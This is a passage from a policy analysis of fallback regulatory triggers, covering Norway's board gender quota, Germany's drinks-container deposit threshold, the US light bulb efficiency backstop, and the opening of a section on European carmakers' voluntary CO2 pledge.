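| January 2004 | 9.0% | not counted |
| January 2005 | 11.8% | not counted |
| July 2005 (test) | 15.5% | 13.1% |
| January 2006 (quota takes effect) | 17.8% | 17.5% |
| January 2007 | 24.6% | 38% |
| July 2007 | 29.8% | 57% |
| January 2008 (deadline) | 36% | 78% |
| February 2008 | 39% | 93% |
| July 2008 | no figure | 95% |

Women's share of board seats rose by about 9 points in the two years before the quota took effect and by about 18 in the two years after, so about a third of the increase up to the deadline came while the target was still voluntary. Before the government threatened a law, women's share at listed companies had grown by only about half a point a year, from 5.9% in 1999 to 7.5% in 2002.

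The voluntary period failed the government's test, because full compliance hardly moved, but it did change many boards. According to Statistics Norway's *A lack of more than 600 women* (2006), 215 companies still had no women on the board when the quota took effect. That was about 44% of companies, down from 77% in 2002. Many had evidently appointed a woman or two, but fewer than required.

Many companies complied late in the binding period. Statistics Norway's *Six out of ten fulfil the gender demands* (2007) shows that 43% still fell short of the quota six months before the deadline. On the day of the deadline, 22% did. In January 2008 the business register wrote to 77 companies and gave them four weeks to comply. By late February it was preparing a second notice for 12 of them. In April it was clear that no company would face dissolution.

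Some of the jump from 78% to 93% in those seven weeks may be due to companies leaving the register, since the total fell from 481 to 459. Even if all of them had been breaking the rule, their leaving would explain only about 4 of the 15 points. The rest must have come from companies changing their boards or from new companies, which had to comply to register.

The letters probably mattered as well as the deadline. A year after their deadline of January 2006, 16% of publicly owned enterprises still did not meet the requirement, according to Statistics Norway's *Twice as many PLC fulfil the gender demands* (2007).

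Hardly anyone expected the state to close a large company over the makeup of its board. The fact sheet calls dissolution unlikely, and the ministry could spare a company for reasons of substantial public interest and fine it instead. The threat worked anyway, perhaps because complying was fairly easy. A company had to replace a few directors, which it could do at an ordinary shareholders' meeting.

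### What the figures can't settle

Every privately owned public limited company faced the same threat of a binding quota at the same time, so there is no unthreatened group of these companies to compare them with. The rise in women's share of board seats during the voluntary period could be due to the threat, the publicity around it, or a change in attitudes that would have happened anyway.

Private limited companies, which the quota didn't cover, are the nearest thing to a comparison group. Statistics Norway's *Limited companies are run by men* (2008) reports that women's share of board seats in private limited companies stayed at 17% during 2007, while in public limited companies it rose from 25% to 36%. Ten years later, the share in private limited companies was still only 18%. This is good evidence that the binding quota caused the 2007 rise, even though private limited companies are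 mostly small family firms whose owners sit on the board. The comparison doesn't cover the years before 2006, when the target was voluntary.

Sweden is another rough comparison. Its companies had 36.1% women on their boards by April 2016 under a voluntary code, according to the EU figures that Campbell and Bohdanowicz reproduce. Norway had reached the same level eight years earlier. But Swedish companies also faced the threat of a quota, which Sweden was considering in 2005, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *Norway pushes ahead with boardroom equality*.

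Norway's main employers' confederation, NHO, opposed the quota but started its own programme, Female Future, which trained women for board seats and kept a database of candidates. Participating member companies promised to appoint at least one woman as a director or manager within two years. Eurofound's *Developments in women's representation on company boards* (2005) describes the programme as a response to the new rules, so some of its effect should be credited to the threat of the quota. Its reach was limited, since only 85 of the more than 500 companies affected were NHO members, according to an NHO director quoted in Nordic Labour Journal.

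The programme may have made the binding period easier by preparing candidates, in which case the two voluntary years weren't entirely lost. But the shortage of candidates seems never to have been the main obstacle. Companies that the state owned outright had reached 40% women on their boards by the middle of 2003, before any law applied to them, because the state as owner voted for women. Most private companies had no single owner who wanted the change.

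It's also unclear when the threat began. Politicians first proposed a quota in 1999, the trade minister announced one in a newspaper in February 2002, Parliament passed it in 2003 and the government activated it in December 2005. Campbell and Bohdanowicz describe two studies of share prices that reached opposite results, partly because one measured the reaction in 2002 and the other in 2005. Similarly, a study of compliance that starts in 2004 misses part of the effect if companies started recruiting women after the 2002 announcement.

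### Companies that changed legal form

The 95% compliance rate in July 2008 covers only companies that were still public limited companies. An unlisted company could escape the quota by converting to a private limited company. Bøhren and Staubo (2013), in *Does mandatory gender balance work?*, found that half the firms changed to a legal form that the quota did not cover. Erdemir, Bergland and Berglann similarly found that of 309 public limited companies in 2002, 141 had converted by the end of 2007. At most 54% of that group therefore remained under the quota at the deadline.

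Most of this movement does not appear in the official totals because new companies kept registering. There were 550 public limited companies in January 2004 and 481 in January 2008.

Researchers disagree about why so many companies converted to a legal form exempt from the quota. Bøhren and Staubo found that companies were more likely to convert if they were small, young, unlisted or had few women on the board, and they take this as a sign that the quota was costly. *Does Mandatory Board Gender-Balancing Reduce Firm Value?* (Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn, 2022) found no relation between converting and a company's shortfall of women directors before the quota. If companies had converted to avoid the quota, those with the largest shortfalls should have been the most likely to do so.

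Company size makes it hard to tell whether the quota caused companies to convert. Small companies had the lowest share of women, under 7% at those with fewer than 49 employees compared with about 17% at those with 100 or more. They also had the least use for a legal form designed for selling shares to the public, so many might have converted without a quota.

The number of public limited companies also kept falling long after the deadline, which points to causes other than the quota. Kilden kjønnsforskning.no's *Gender quotas on corporate boards?* (2023) gives 554 such companies in 2003 and 229 in 2021, and Seierstad, a researcher interviewed for it, disputes that the quota was the reason. Nearly all the remaining companies had complied by 2008, so they no longer had to rebuild their boards to stay public. However, Bøhren and Staubo found that some private companies hesitated to become public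 once doing so meant meeting a quota, which would lower the total for years.

Some companies probably did change their legal form to avoid the quota, but the evidence doesn't establish how many. IndustryWeek's *Norway Marching Towards Gender Equality in the Boardroom* (2007) counted 79 companies that still had all-male boards that November, just before the deadline. Only eight were listed. The other 71 were small family investment firms, which one person quoted in the article said could change their legal form painlessly. Even if all 71 did, they would account for only half of the 141 conversions in Erdemir and colleagues' sample.

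In 2003, the Socialist Left proposed extending the quota to private limited companies with more than 30 employees. That would have stopped larger firms from avoiding the quota by becoming private limited companies, though probably not the family investment firms. Parliament did not extend the quota to larger private limited companies until December 2023.

### The Dutch target that expired

The Netherlands took a softer approach. In 2011 it passed a law setting a 30% target for women on the executive and supervisory boards of large companies. There were no sanctions, and a company that missed the target only had to explain why. The target also had an expiry date, with nothing stricter set to replace it.

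The target lapsed at the start of 2016. Parliament renewed it in 2017, but only until 2020. A quota took effect in 2022, requiring that women and men each hold at least a third of the seats on the supervisory boards of listed companies. Any appointment that breaks this rule is void.

Women held 28.1% of Dutch board seats in April 2016, close to the target and slightly above Britain's 27.1% under a voluntary code. These EU figures cover only the largest listed companies, but the target also applied to thousands of others, so they are weak evidence of how well the target worked.

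Dutch companies could gain by waiting, because the sunset clause ended their duty to explain themselves on the expiry date. Norwegian companies could also gain by waiting, but only until the government acted. When the voluntary effort failed in Norway, ministers brought in, within six months of the count, a quota that Parliament had already passed. Dutch ministers had to get a new law through Parliament, and their quota took effect six years after the target first lapsed.

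## Germany's deposit on throwaway bottles, 1991 to 2003

Germany's packaging ordinance of June 1991 set a numerical target, whereas Norwegian ministers never said how many companies had to comply for them to leave the quota unused. Refillable bottles had to keep at least 72% of the German market for beer, mineral water and several other drinks, or shops would have to charge a deposit on throwaway cans and bottles. No company had to sell refillables, so the target was voluntary and the deposit was the fallback rule.

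The 72% target mostly required the industry to maintain its existing share of refillables. Adamski (2002) reports in *Dosenpfand und Kreislaufwirtschaft* that refillables held 71.69% of the market in 1991 and 73.55% in 1993. Their share then declined, falling below 72% in 1997. Shops began charging the deposit on 1 January 2003, five years after the end of 1997.

### How the trigger worked

The ordinance obliged shops and producers to take back used packaging. They could avoid this duty by joining a nationwide collection scheme, Duales System Deutschland, which industry set up the same year. Members of the scheme did not have to charge a deposit either. For drinks, that exemption depended on the refillable share staying at 72% or more. The deposit was therefore in the ordinance from the start, and a fall below 72% only removed the exemption.

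A new ordinance kept this design in 1998. The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Germany* (2004) reproduces the text, which sets out the following steps:

1. The government publishes the refillable share every year.
2. If the share for a calendar year is below 72%, a repeat survey covers the 12 months after publication.
3. If the repeat result is also below 72%, the exemption ends on the first day of the sixth calendar month after the government publishes that result.
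4. The exemption ends only for those drinks whose own refillable share is lower than it was in 1991.

Sellers then had to charge a deposit of at least 25 cents on each throwaway container, or 50 cents on the largest ones. If the refillable share recovered, they could get the exemption back.

According to Hey (2002), the second survey was meant to show whether the share had recovered. It also guarded against a false alarm, since the 1997 share was 71.33%, only two-thirds of a point below the 72% threshold. An odd year or an error in the figures could explain a gap that small. Because of the second survey, the deposit could not begin until at least a year and a half after the first breach was published.

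The federal government was responsible for the surveys, and the environment ministry published the results. According to a later survey by Germany's federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2025), the market research firm GVM compiled the 1991 to 2003 figures for the agency. The companies that stood to lose from the deposit could dispute the figures but did not publish them.

### Five years from breach to deposit

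| Step | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Government counts and publishes the 1997 share | End of 1997 to January 1999 | 13 months |
| Repeat survey | February 1999 to January 2000 | 12 months, set by the ordinance |
| Government publishes the repeat result | January 2000 to July 2002 | About 29 months |
| Notice before the deposit starts | July 2002 to 1 January 2003 | About 6 months, set by the ordinance |

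The ordinance itself accounts for only about 18 of the 60 months. During the long third step, the government ran another repeat survey, from May 2000 to April 2001, apparently because the 1998 share of 70.13% was also a breach and started its own cycle. The refillable share in this survey was 63.81%. The cabinet confirmed the results on 20 March 2002, when, as Environment Daily's *Fall in German refillable packs confirmed* (2002) describes, they were already broadly known. The government formally published them four months later.

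The mechanism was automatic on paper, as Adamski says, but the last waiting period began only when the government chose to publish the survey result. Ministers could therefore influence the date, though not the rule. Fruit juice went through the same procedure even more slowly. The breach recorded for 1999 was supposed to lead to a deposit on juice. The repeat survey ended in September 2002, and the government published the result on 8 October 2004, according to the Bundestag's *Dritte Verordnung zur Änderung der Verpackungsverordnung* (2004). Juice sellers would have had to charge a deposit from April 2005 if an amendment had not exempted them.

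### What opponents did in the meantime

In November 2000 a group of large brewers, soft drink makers and retailers asked Berlin's administrative court for an urgent order to stop the ministry publishing the repeat result, because publication would start the six-month period. They argued that the government had got the 1997 figure wrong, and that the whole rule was invalid because it restricted their freedom to do business.

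The court turned them down in August 2001. It reasoned that publishing a number is a factual event, which a court cannot forbid, and that companies could challenge the deposit itself afterwards. In February 2002 an appeal court held instead that the publication was an official act that companies could contest, but it found no legal flaw and ruled that the 1997 figure had become final. On 24 June 2002 the Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear the companies' case. Three months before the deposit began, the Berlin court rejected an urgent application from the Rewe supermarket group and more than 1,700 other retailers. A court in Düsseldorf, however, found the deposit unlawful, and the government appealed.

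The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules on free trade between members, sent Germany its first formal complaint in December 1995, two years before the refillable share fell below 72%. Can makers were meanwhile accusing the environment minister, Angela Merkel, of bias against metal cans, according to Packaging World's *Do Germany's package restrictions restrict trade?* The Commission's case concerned foreign mineral water. EU law required producers to bottle it at the spring, so refillable bottles had to travel all the way back there. Foreign producers sold about 71% of their water in Germany in throwaway plastic, while German producers used refillables for about 90% of theirs. The Commission sued in December 2001 and won three years later.

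In 2001 the coalition of Social Democrats and Greens proposed to drop the 72% threshold and impose a deposit directly on containers that were bad for the environment. The draft, printed by the Bundestag as *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Verpackungsverordnung* (2001), acknowledges that the threat of a deposit was no longer enough. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, rejected the plan and backed a new voluntary pledge instead. Industry would promise to sell at least 24.5 billion litres a year in environmentally sound containers, and would pay a penalty of up to 500 million marks if sales in refillables fell below 21.5 billion litres two years in a row.

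This pledge was far weaker than the rule it would have replaced. Germans had bought about 22 billion litres in refillables in 1998, so the penalty would have applied only if that volume fell further. Because the threshold was a volume rather than a share of sales, throwaway sales could grow without limit as long as refillable sales stayed above it. Two ministries had estimated the deposit's extra cost at 265 million marks a year, and the maximum penalty was slightly less than two years of that cost.

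The Bundesrat could block the amendment but could not repeal the existing ordinance on its own. With neither the government's plan nor the pledge in force, the ordinance remained and led to the deposit. By then, the ordinance's opponents included the Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats, who had been in government when it was written in 1991.

### Delay or ordinary legal challenge?

The Constitutional Court's decision is the best evidence that the companies were deliberately delaying. The judges pointed out that the companies had known since January 1999 that a repeat survey was coming and what would follow from a second breach. The companies had even announced an ordinary lawsuit, in which a court could have examined the conflicting studies on whether a deposit would help refillables, but they never filed it and asked only for urgent orders. The environment minister, Jürgen Trittin,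 accused the throwaway industry of wilfully wasting time, and Adamski thinks he was probably right. However, a company facing a large investment would naturally ask for an urgent order first.

In August 2001 the Berlin court expected the ministry to publish the repeat result in September. The ministry published it in July 2002, the month after the Constitutional Court turned the companies away. Ministers may have been waiting for that court's decision, or the failed amendment may have delayed them. The ministries estimated the extra cost at about €135 million a year, so a ten-month delay would have saved the industry about €110 million.

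The rest of the wait came before the lawsuits. Counting the 1997 share took more than a year, and then ten months passed between the end of the first repeat survey and the companies' application.

In the Commission's case, the European Court of Justice accepted that a deposit could help the environment, but ruled that six months was too little time for mineral water producers to prepare. Germany could not count the earlier years as notice, because until the government published the second result, nobody could be sure whether or when the deposit would come. In a parallel case summarised by the UN legal database InforMEA, the court added that a state must make sure there are enough places to return the containers.

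The deposit caught retailers unprepared when it took effect in January 2003, apparently because they had been so confident of winning in court, according to a Euromonitor analysis in the trade publication Just Drinks. The discounter Aldi had sold off its throwaway stock at half price over Christmas. A national return system was planned for October. Until it opened, customers could get their deposit back only from the shop where they had bought the drink, and only with a receipt.

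### Why one company had little reason to act

As in Norway, a company could not escape the rule on its own, because the threshold applied to the whole market. Suppose a bottler has 1% of the market and moves a fifth of its sales from refillable to throwaway bottles. The national refillable share falls by 0.2 percentage points, which will hardly ever decide whether it drops below 72%. The bottler keeps all the savings, so it has a strong incentive to free-ride. Once a breach looked likely, bottlers did best by selling as many throwaway bottles as they could before the deposit took effect.

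The deposit was little threat to companies that kept their refillables, because it would fall on their competitors. Adamski describes large bottlers and retail chains using cheap throwaway packaging to push out smaller producers, who had invested in refillables because they trusted the ordinance. Many medium-sized brewers therefore wanted the deposit. The threat was aimed at companies that sold throwaways, and each could reasonably think its own choices made no difference.

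The European Court of Justice viewed the incentive more favorably, reasoning that companies were encouraged to use refillables because any increase in throwaway sales made the deposit more likely. That is correct for the industry as a whole, but the effect on a single company is tiny. The government had tried to narrow the problem by exempting any type of drink that kept its own 1991 share of refillables, so that brewers would be responsible for beer but not for lemonade. But beer alone had far too many producers for this to work, and in its 2004 memorandum on the next amendment, *Begründung zum Entwurf Dritte Verordnung zur Änderung der Verpackungsverordnung*, the government admitted that joint responsibility had not had the desired effect.

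The threat was also mild. The ministries put the extra cost of a deposit at about one cent per container. Industry's forecasts were much higher. The brewers' association expected running costs above €3 billion a year and 20,000 lost jobs.

The threshold may still have helped for a while. Refillables held roughly the same share in 1997 as in 1991, although there is no similar market without a threshold for comparison. Plastic then became more popular, growing from 5% of bottled water in 1997 to 26% in 2002, according to Euromonitor. The refillable share fell by about three percentage points between 1993 and 1998, then by more than six in little over two years. New packaging probably explains much of the acceleration, but by then companies also knew that a first breach of the threshold had been recorded.

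### What the deposit changed

The deposit reduced litter. Jürgen Resch, head of the campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, said in DW's *A decade of deposits* (2013) that two to three billion fewer cans and bottles were thrown away each year. His group had estimated the whole problem at two to three billion before the deposit, so he was in effect saying that it had disappeared. Cantner, Gerstmayr and colleagues (2010) evaluated the deposit for the Umweltbundesamt in *Bewertung der Verpackungsverordnung*. The agency's summary, *Pfand macht's möglich*, reports less rubbish in streets and squares, and says customers returned more containers, already sorted by material, which made plastic and aluminium easier to recycle.

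The refillable share, which the mechanism was meant to protect, kept falling. Among drinks subject to the deposit, it fell from 70.4% in 2000 to 43.1% in 2020, according to the Umweltbundesamt's *Reusable Packaging*. (The 2000 figure is higher than the 63.81% that triggered the deposit because the official threshold also covered juice and wine.) The agency concludes that the deposit has increased plastic recycling but has not strengthened reuse. The soft drinks industry's association, wafg, agrees that it did not raise the refillable share.

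The government was more hopeful at first. In its 2004 memorandum, it credited the deposit with stabilising refillables and with a far stronger effect than the threat of one had ever had. One submission to a Bundestag hearing on the amendment predicted that the gain would not last.

Part of the explanation is that customers get the deposit back when they return the bottle, so throwaways stay cheap. The return rules also favoured plastic. Shops that sold cans had to accept cans bought anywhere, and many stopped selling them. Some chains then designed plastic bottles in their own shapes so that they had to take back only the bottles they had sold, until the government closed this loophole.

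Resch argued that the refillable share would have fallen even further without the deposit. Fruit juice carried no deposit, and only 6% of it came in refillables by 2013. Gerhard Kotschik, a packaging expert at the Umweltbundesamt, also thought the share would have been lower, and blamed the decline partly on one-stop shopping and on older customers who prefer light bottles. The argument is plausible, but juice is weak evidence for it because cartons already dominated that market before 2003. About 90% of beer was still sold in refillable bottles in 2013, but the deposit may not be the reason, because German beer drinkers dislike plastic.

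The amendment that followed permanently ended the link between the deposit and the refillable share. The deposit now applied to nearly all throwaway containers for the main drinks, though juice was exempt, as were drinks cartons. A new 80% target counted cartons alongside refillables and, as the conservation group NABU (2017) notes, carried no sanction. The present target is 70% for refillables alone. Their share was 34.3% in 2023, according to Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2026), a figure that appears to include wine and milk.

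## The fallback standard for American light bulbs, 2007 to 2023

In 2007 the US Congress wrote a fallback rule for light bulbs, to take effect in 2020 if the Department of Energy had not produced an adequate rule of its own. The Department missed its deadline, but by 2019 its leaders opposed the fallback and denied that the conditions for it had been met. Full enforcement began only in 2023.

The case tests whether an automatic trigger takes effect when the officials who must carry it out don't want it to. It offers little evidence on whether the threat of regulation persuades firms to volunteer, because the fallback stood in for a rule the agency hadn't issued, not for a voluntary code.

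### What Congress wrote

The clause is part of the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007. It covers "general service lamps", which are roughly the bulbs people use for everyday lighting. Engineers measure a bulb's efficiency by the light it gives, in lumens, for each watt of electricity. A traditional incandescent bulb gives about 14 lumens per watt. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2022), the regulation that eventually brought the fallback into force, sets out the steps:

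1. By 1 January 2014 the Department had to start a rulemaking, the formal process by which an American agency writes a regulation. It had to decide whether to tighten the standards for these bulbs and whether to keep the exemptions for certain incandescent types.
2. It had to consider a minimum of 45 lumens per watt.
3. If it decided to tighten the standards for incandescent bulbs, it had to publish the new rule by 1 January 2017 and give manufacturers at least three years to comply.
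4. If it did not complete this work as the Act required, or if its rule saved less energy than a 45-lumen minimum would, the Secretary of Energy had to prohibit the sale of bulbs below 45 lumens per watt from 1 January 2020.

GE Lighting told the Department that the minimum would eliminate every incandescent and halogen bulb then in production. Compact fluorescent and LED bulbs could meet it. Congress also allowed California and Nevada to apply the Department's rule or the fallback two years early, from January 2018.

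The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *U.S. Department of Energy Finalizes Rules to Impose Stringent Efficiency Standard* describes the clause as a way to push the Department to act quickly. The clause was a weak incentive because bulb makers, not officials, would bear the cost of a missed deadline. Officials who wanted a strict standard could get one by doing nothing, without having to show that it was economically justified.

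### How the Department changed its mind twice

From 2011, a clause in Congress's spending laws barred the Department from using money to implement or enforce the existing standards for incandescent bulbs. The Department concluded that the clause also prevented it from studying whether to tighten them. In March 2016 it announced that it would therefore be unable to finish the work the Act required, so the fallback, which was much stricter than the standards Congress had stopped it from enforcing, would apply automatically from 2020.

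The deadline of 1 January 2017 passed without a new standard. On 18 January the Department stated that it would have to prohibit sales of bulbs below 45 lumens per watt from 2020, though it might give manufacturers extra time. On 19 January, the day before President Trump took office, it published two rules that ended many of the exemptions, including those for candle-shaped bulbs and for the reflector bulbs used in recessed ceiling lights.

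The National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA) sued over the new definitions in March 2017. The Department settled by agreeing to ask for data on incandescent bulbs, and the spending ban expired that May. On 5 September 2019 the Department withdrew the 2017 definitions and declared that nothing had yet set off the fallback. On 27 December, five days before the sales ban was due to start, it published a decision that the standards for incandescent bulbs did not need to change.

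Fifteen states, New York City, the District of Columbia and six campaign groups asked a federal appeals court in November 2019 to overturn the September decision. In March 2021, before hearing oral argument, the court put the case on hold because the Department was reconsidering the decision. President Biden had ordered a review on his first day in office.

In a reversal published on 9 May 2022, the Department held that the ban should have applied from 1 January 2020 and that the Act gave it no choice about that date. It nonetheless made the ban effective from 25 July 2022 and promised to enforce it in stages, acknowledging that its changes of position might have hurt manufacturers and retailers.

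NEMA wanted a year to stop production and at least another year to clear stock. Retailers reported keeping six to twelve months' supply of incandescent bulbs. The California Energy Commission wanted immediate enforcement, because manufacturers had known since January 2017 that the Department had missed its deadline. The Department's timetable led to full enforcement by July 2023, according to Buildings' *DOE moves forward with 45-lm/W backstop on general service lamps* (2022). Under the Department's final reading of the Act, the ban took legal effect two and a half years late and was fully enforced about three and a half years late.

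### The words in dispute

The two sides disagreed about four phrases in the Act.

| Words in the Act | Reading that avoids the ban | Reading that brings the ban |
|---|---|---|
| If the Secretary "determines that the standards" for incandescent bulbs "should be amended" | The 2017 deadline binds only a Secretary who has decided to tighten the standards | The decision itself was due by January 2017 |
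| "fails to complete a rulemaking" | Nobody can fail at a duty that does not yet exist | The Department finished late and left out required steps |
| "the Secretary shall prohibit the sale" | Sales stay legal until the Secretary issues an order | The ban applies anyway, and publishing it is a formality |
| "general service lamp" | The exempt types stay exempt | Most exempt types that people use for ordinary lighting lose their exemption |

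The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2019) gives the case against the ban, which rests mainly on the "if" in the first phrase. Other parts of the same law require the Department to publish a rule by a fixed date regardless, but the Department argued that this deadline applied "if, and only if" the Secretary had decided that the standards needed to change. If the deadline always applied, it argued, a Secretary who thought the existing standards adequate would still have to issue new ones, and a ban could fall on bulbs whose standards he was still reviewing. The Department added that it had started work on time and that the spending ban had prevented the necessary analysis until after the deadline.

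This is a reasonable reading of one sentence, but it would limit the fallback to cases where the Secretary had already decided that stricter standards were necessary and then published them late or made them too weak. A Secretary who opposed stricter standards could avoid the fallback by deciding against them or by never deciding at all.

Two Californian utilities argued in 2019 that letting California and Nevada start early would be pointless if the Department of Energy had unlimited time to decide. The Department adopted a similar argument in 2022. It reasoned that because those states could act from January 2018, Congress must have expected everyone to know the outcome by January 2017. The Department also found that its 2019 decision would have failed the Act's conditions even without a deadline. It had considered the 45-lumen minimum only for incandescent bulbs, not for all general service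 lamps, and had never compared the savings from its own decision with those from the minimum.

The third phrase, on the Secretary's duty to prohibit sales, raised the question of who could declare that the fallback applied. NEMA argued that the ban was not "self-executing" and needed an order from the Secretary. On that view, the Secretary's own failure triggered the fallback, but the Secretary also had to announce that failure.

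### California acts without the Department

California's regulator adopted the 45-lumen minimum, effective January 2018. NEMA sued, arguing that federal law overrode the state's rules. In December 2017 a federal judge refused to rule for NEMA because the court could not find that the Department had done what the Act required, according to Midpage's case summary, *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. California Energy Commission* (2017). NEMA dropped the case in April 2018 and agreed not to bring the same claims again, according to the order posted on Justia, *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. California Energy Commission* (2018).

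In November 2019 California extended the minimum to the wider range of bulbs in the 2017 definitions, which the Department had just withdrawn. Manufacturers sued again. On 31 December, the day before the extension took effect, the judge refused to block it (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Denying Temporary Restraining Order*, 2019). The order states that the Department neither began a rulemaking by January 2014 nor adopted a final rule by January 2017. The Department, however, counted a December 2013 notice of a public meeting as the start of the rulemaking.

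The order was a preliminary ruling, made within three weeks of the complaint, and no higher court reviewed it. NEMA (2020) announced two weeks later that it had dropped the case, but maintained that only the federal definition was valid. Even so, the ruling let the fallback apply on time in a state with 11% to 12% of the national bulb market, according to an industry figure in Utility Dive. Utilities in the state later told the Department that the regulator had reported no consumer complaints about finding bulbs.

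California succeeded because Congress had given it the power to act if the Department of Energy did not. When California and the Department disagreed about whether the Department had failed to act, a court could decide quickly because manufacturers had to sue to block a rule that was about to take effect. In the other states, opponents of the Department's decision had to sue to bring a rule into force, and sales of inefficient bulbs continued while they waited.

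### A sales trigger in the same Act

The 2007 Act also contains a sales trigger for five kinds of exempt bulb, including "rough service" and "vibration service" bulbs, which have sturdier filaments to withstand knocks and shaking. If annual sales of one kind exceeded twice the forecast, the Department had a year to write a standard for it. If the Department missed that deadline, a limit in the Act applied, which for vibration service bulbs was 40 watts and one bulb per package.

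In 2015 manufacturers sold 7.1 million vibration service bulbs against a forecast of 2.6 million, and 10.9 million rough service bulbs against a forecast of 5 million. The Department of Energy wrote no standard by the end of 2016. In December 2017, under the same administration that later denied that the general fallback applied, the department put the fallback limits for these bulbs into its regulations. It did not ask for public comment, because the fallback applied "without discretion". The limits covered bulbs made from 25 January 2018, but the department's *Enforcement Policy Statement* (2018) spared some bulbs made before May under existing contracts from enforcement.

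The Department of Energy itself argued in 2019 that sales figures were objective criteria, whereas the general fallback depended on a decision by the Secretary. As with Germany's 72% threshold for refillable bottles, officials could be slow to act on the sales figures but could not easily deny them.

Less money was also at stake. The Department valued the whole market for rough and vibration service bulbs at about $35 million a year, so few companies had much reason to fight. The trigger relied on sales figures from NEMA, which represents the industry that would bear the limits. It worked only partly. In 2018, sales of rough service bulbs were below their forecast, but sales of vibration service bulbs were still more than twice their forecast, according to the Department of Energy (2019).

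### What the delay cost, and what the market did

The best-known estimates of the cost come from supporters of the ban, who submitted them to the Department before the 2022 decision. The California Energy Commission and two consumer groups put it at nearly $300 million a month in lost savings on electricity bills, along with 800,000 tons of carbon emissions. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for efficiency rules, and its allies estimated that six months' sales of inefficient bulbs would add $1.8 billion to consumers' bills, or $300 million a month. The Department itself expected the 2022 rules to save consumers nearly $3 billion a year, or about $250 million a month, according to LED professional's *DOE Finalizes Two New Rules for General Service Lamps* (2022).

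At $300 million a month, the 42 months from January 2020 to July 2023 would add up to $12.6 billion. This figure is rough. Inefficient bulbs had a larger share of sales in 2020 than in 2022, which would raise the total. But the estimates count savings on bills without subtracting the higher price of LED bulbs, and stores would have needed time to sell their remaining stock even if the ban had taken effect on time.

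The Department estimated in 2016 that the minimum would save about 3 quadrillion British thermal units of energy on bulbs sold between 2020 and 2049, or roughly 3% of what the United States uses in a year. Nobody seems to have calculated how much the delay reduced these savings.

In 2019 the Department argued that nothing would be lost, because anyone who wanted an LED bulb could buy one and the market was "successfully transitioning to LEDs regardless of government regulation." In a statement reprinted by tEDmag, Energy Secretary Dan Brouillette said the decision protected consumer choice. The Department of Energy (2019) also warned that more efficient incandescent bulbs could cost over 300% more. That comparison was of limited use, since most buyers who gave up an incandescent bulb would choose an LED. California's regulator calculated that an LED replacing a 60-watt bulb used 80% less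 electricity and recovered any extra cost within a year.

The Department was right about the direction of the market. Incandescent and halogen bulbs made up 33% of the market for standard pear-shaped bulbs in 2020, and the industry expected that share to fall to 23% by the third quarter of 2021, according to figures that Californian utilities submitted. Their share was higher among decorative bulbs, and two consumer groups told the Department before its 2022 decision that incandescent bulbs still made up about 40% of all sales. NEMA predicted that hardly any halogen bulbs would be on sale within about five years, even without a ban.

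This trend means the delay lost a larger share of the ban's possible benefit. If LEDs were going to take over anyway, most of that benefit would have come in the first few years, which the ban missed.

The switch to LEDs was also uneven. LEDs made up 73% of New York's bulb sales in 2020, but in some places less efficient types made up more than half. Consumer groups cited a 2018 University of Michigan study which found that shops in disadvantaged areas stocked more inefficient bulbs or charged higher prices. A late ban therefore probably cost poorer households the most, although retailers argued that these households had been slow to switch because LEDs cost more to buy.

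The fallback minimum of 45 lumens per watt had also become outdated. Free-market groups that opposed the ban told the Department that the average bulb already gave 70. The minimum still removed the old technology, but it put no pressure on LED makers. The Department adopted new standards in April 2024, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Department of Energy Issues Final Rule on Light Bulbs*.

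### Wording that officials could not have avoided

Congress could have closed most of the gaps by making it illegal in the Act itself to sell bulbs below 45 lumens per watt from 1 January 2020 unless the Department had published a stricter standard by 1 January 2017. Anyone could have checked whether such a standard existed, and the Secretary would not have had to issue an order. The free-market groups arguing against the ban noted that the appliance law has many minimum standards that start on a named date, so Congress knew how to write one and had not done so here.

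Better wording would not have forced an unwilling Department to pursue sellers, so someone else needed the power to enforce the rule. California's regulator argued that state attorneys general already had this power and could use it whatever the Department did.

What officials want can matter more than the type of trigger. Norwegian ministers had full discretion over the boardroom quota and used it within six months of the test, because they wanted the quota. The American clause left officials much less discretion, at least on paper, and took far longer to take effect.

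The dispute also weakened the warning to industry. Congress had set the date twelve years in advance, but four months before it arrived, the Department told manufacturers that the date did not apply. State attorneys general told the Department about a survey for New York's energy agency, in which manufacturers expected stricter standards but would not change their products until they were highly certain the rules would take effect.

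## Car industry agreements with no trigger: European emissions and American braking

European carmakers promised in 1998 to reduce their new cars' emissions, and American carmakers promised in 2016 to improve their new cars' braking. Officials were considering regulation in both cases. Neither promise had a conversion clause, so the two cases give some idea of what voluntary agreements achieve when firms face only a general possibility of a law.

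### Europe's 140-gram promise

In June 1996 EU environment ministers set a goal of cutting the average new car's carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions from 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 120 by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The European Parliament wanted legal limits and objected to any agreement with the industry. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, negotiated an agreement anyway, and its *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998) reproduces the text.

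The eleven companies in the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) promised that the cars they sold in the EU would emit an average of 140 g of CO2 per kilometre by 2008, a cut of 25% from 1995. The Commission calculated that this would provide about 70% of the cut needed to reach 120 g, and it expected car taxes and fuel-economy labels to help with the rest. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach 140 g by 2009.

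ACEA described its promise as a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new rules on fuel consumption or CO2, as long as it kept that promise. In its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the European Commission stated that it "intends to present a legislative proposal" if the carmakers missed the 2008 target or made too little progress towards it, unless it accepted that the failure was outside their control. The Commission would therefore judge both the progress and the excuses, and ministers and Parliament would still have to pass any proposal before it became law.

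Individual companies risked little by failing to cut emissions. The target applied to ACEA as a whole, and the official progress reports would not give any company's results, on the grounds that this would distort competition. A company that mostly sold heavy cars could free-ride on other members' cuts without its customers finding out.

### Falling behind while passing the checkpoint

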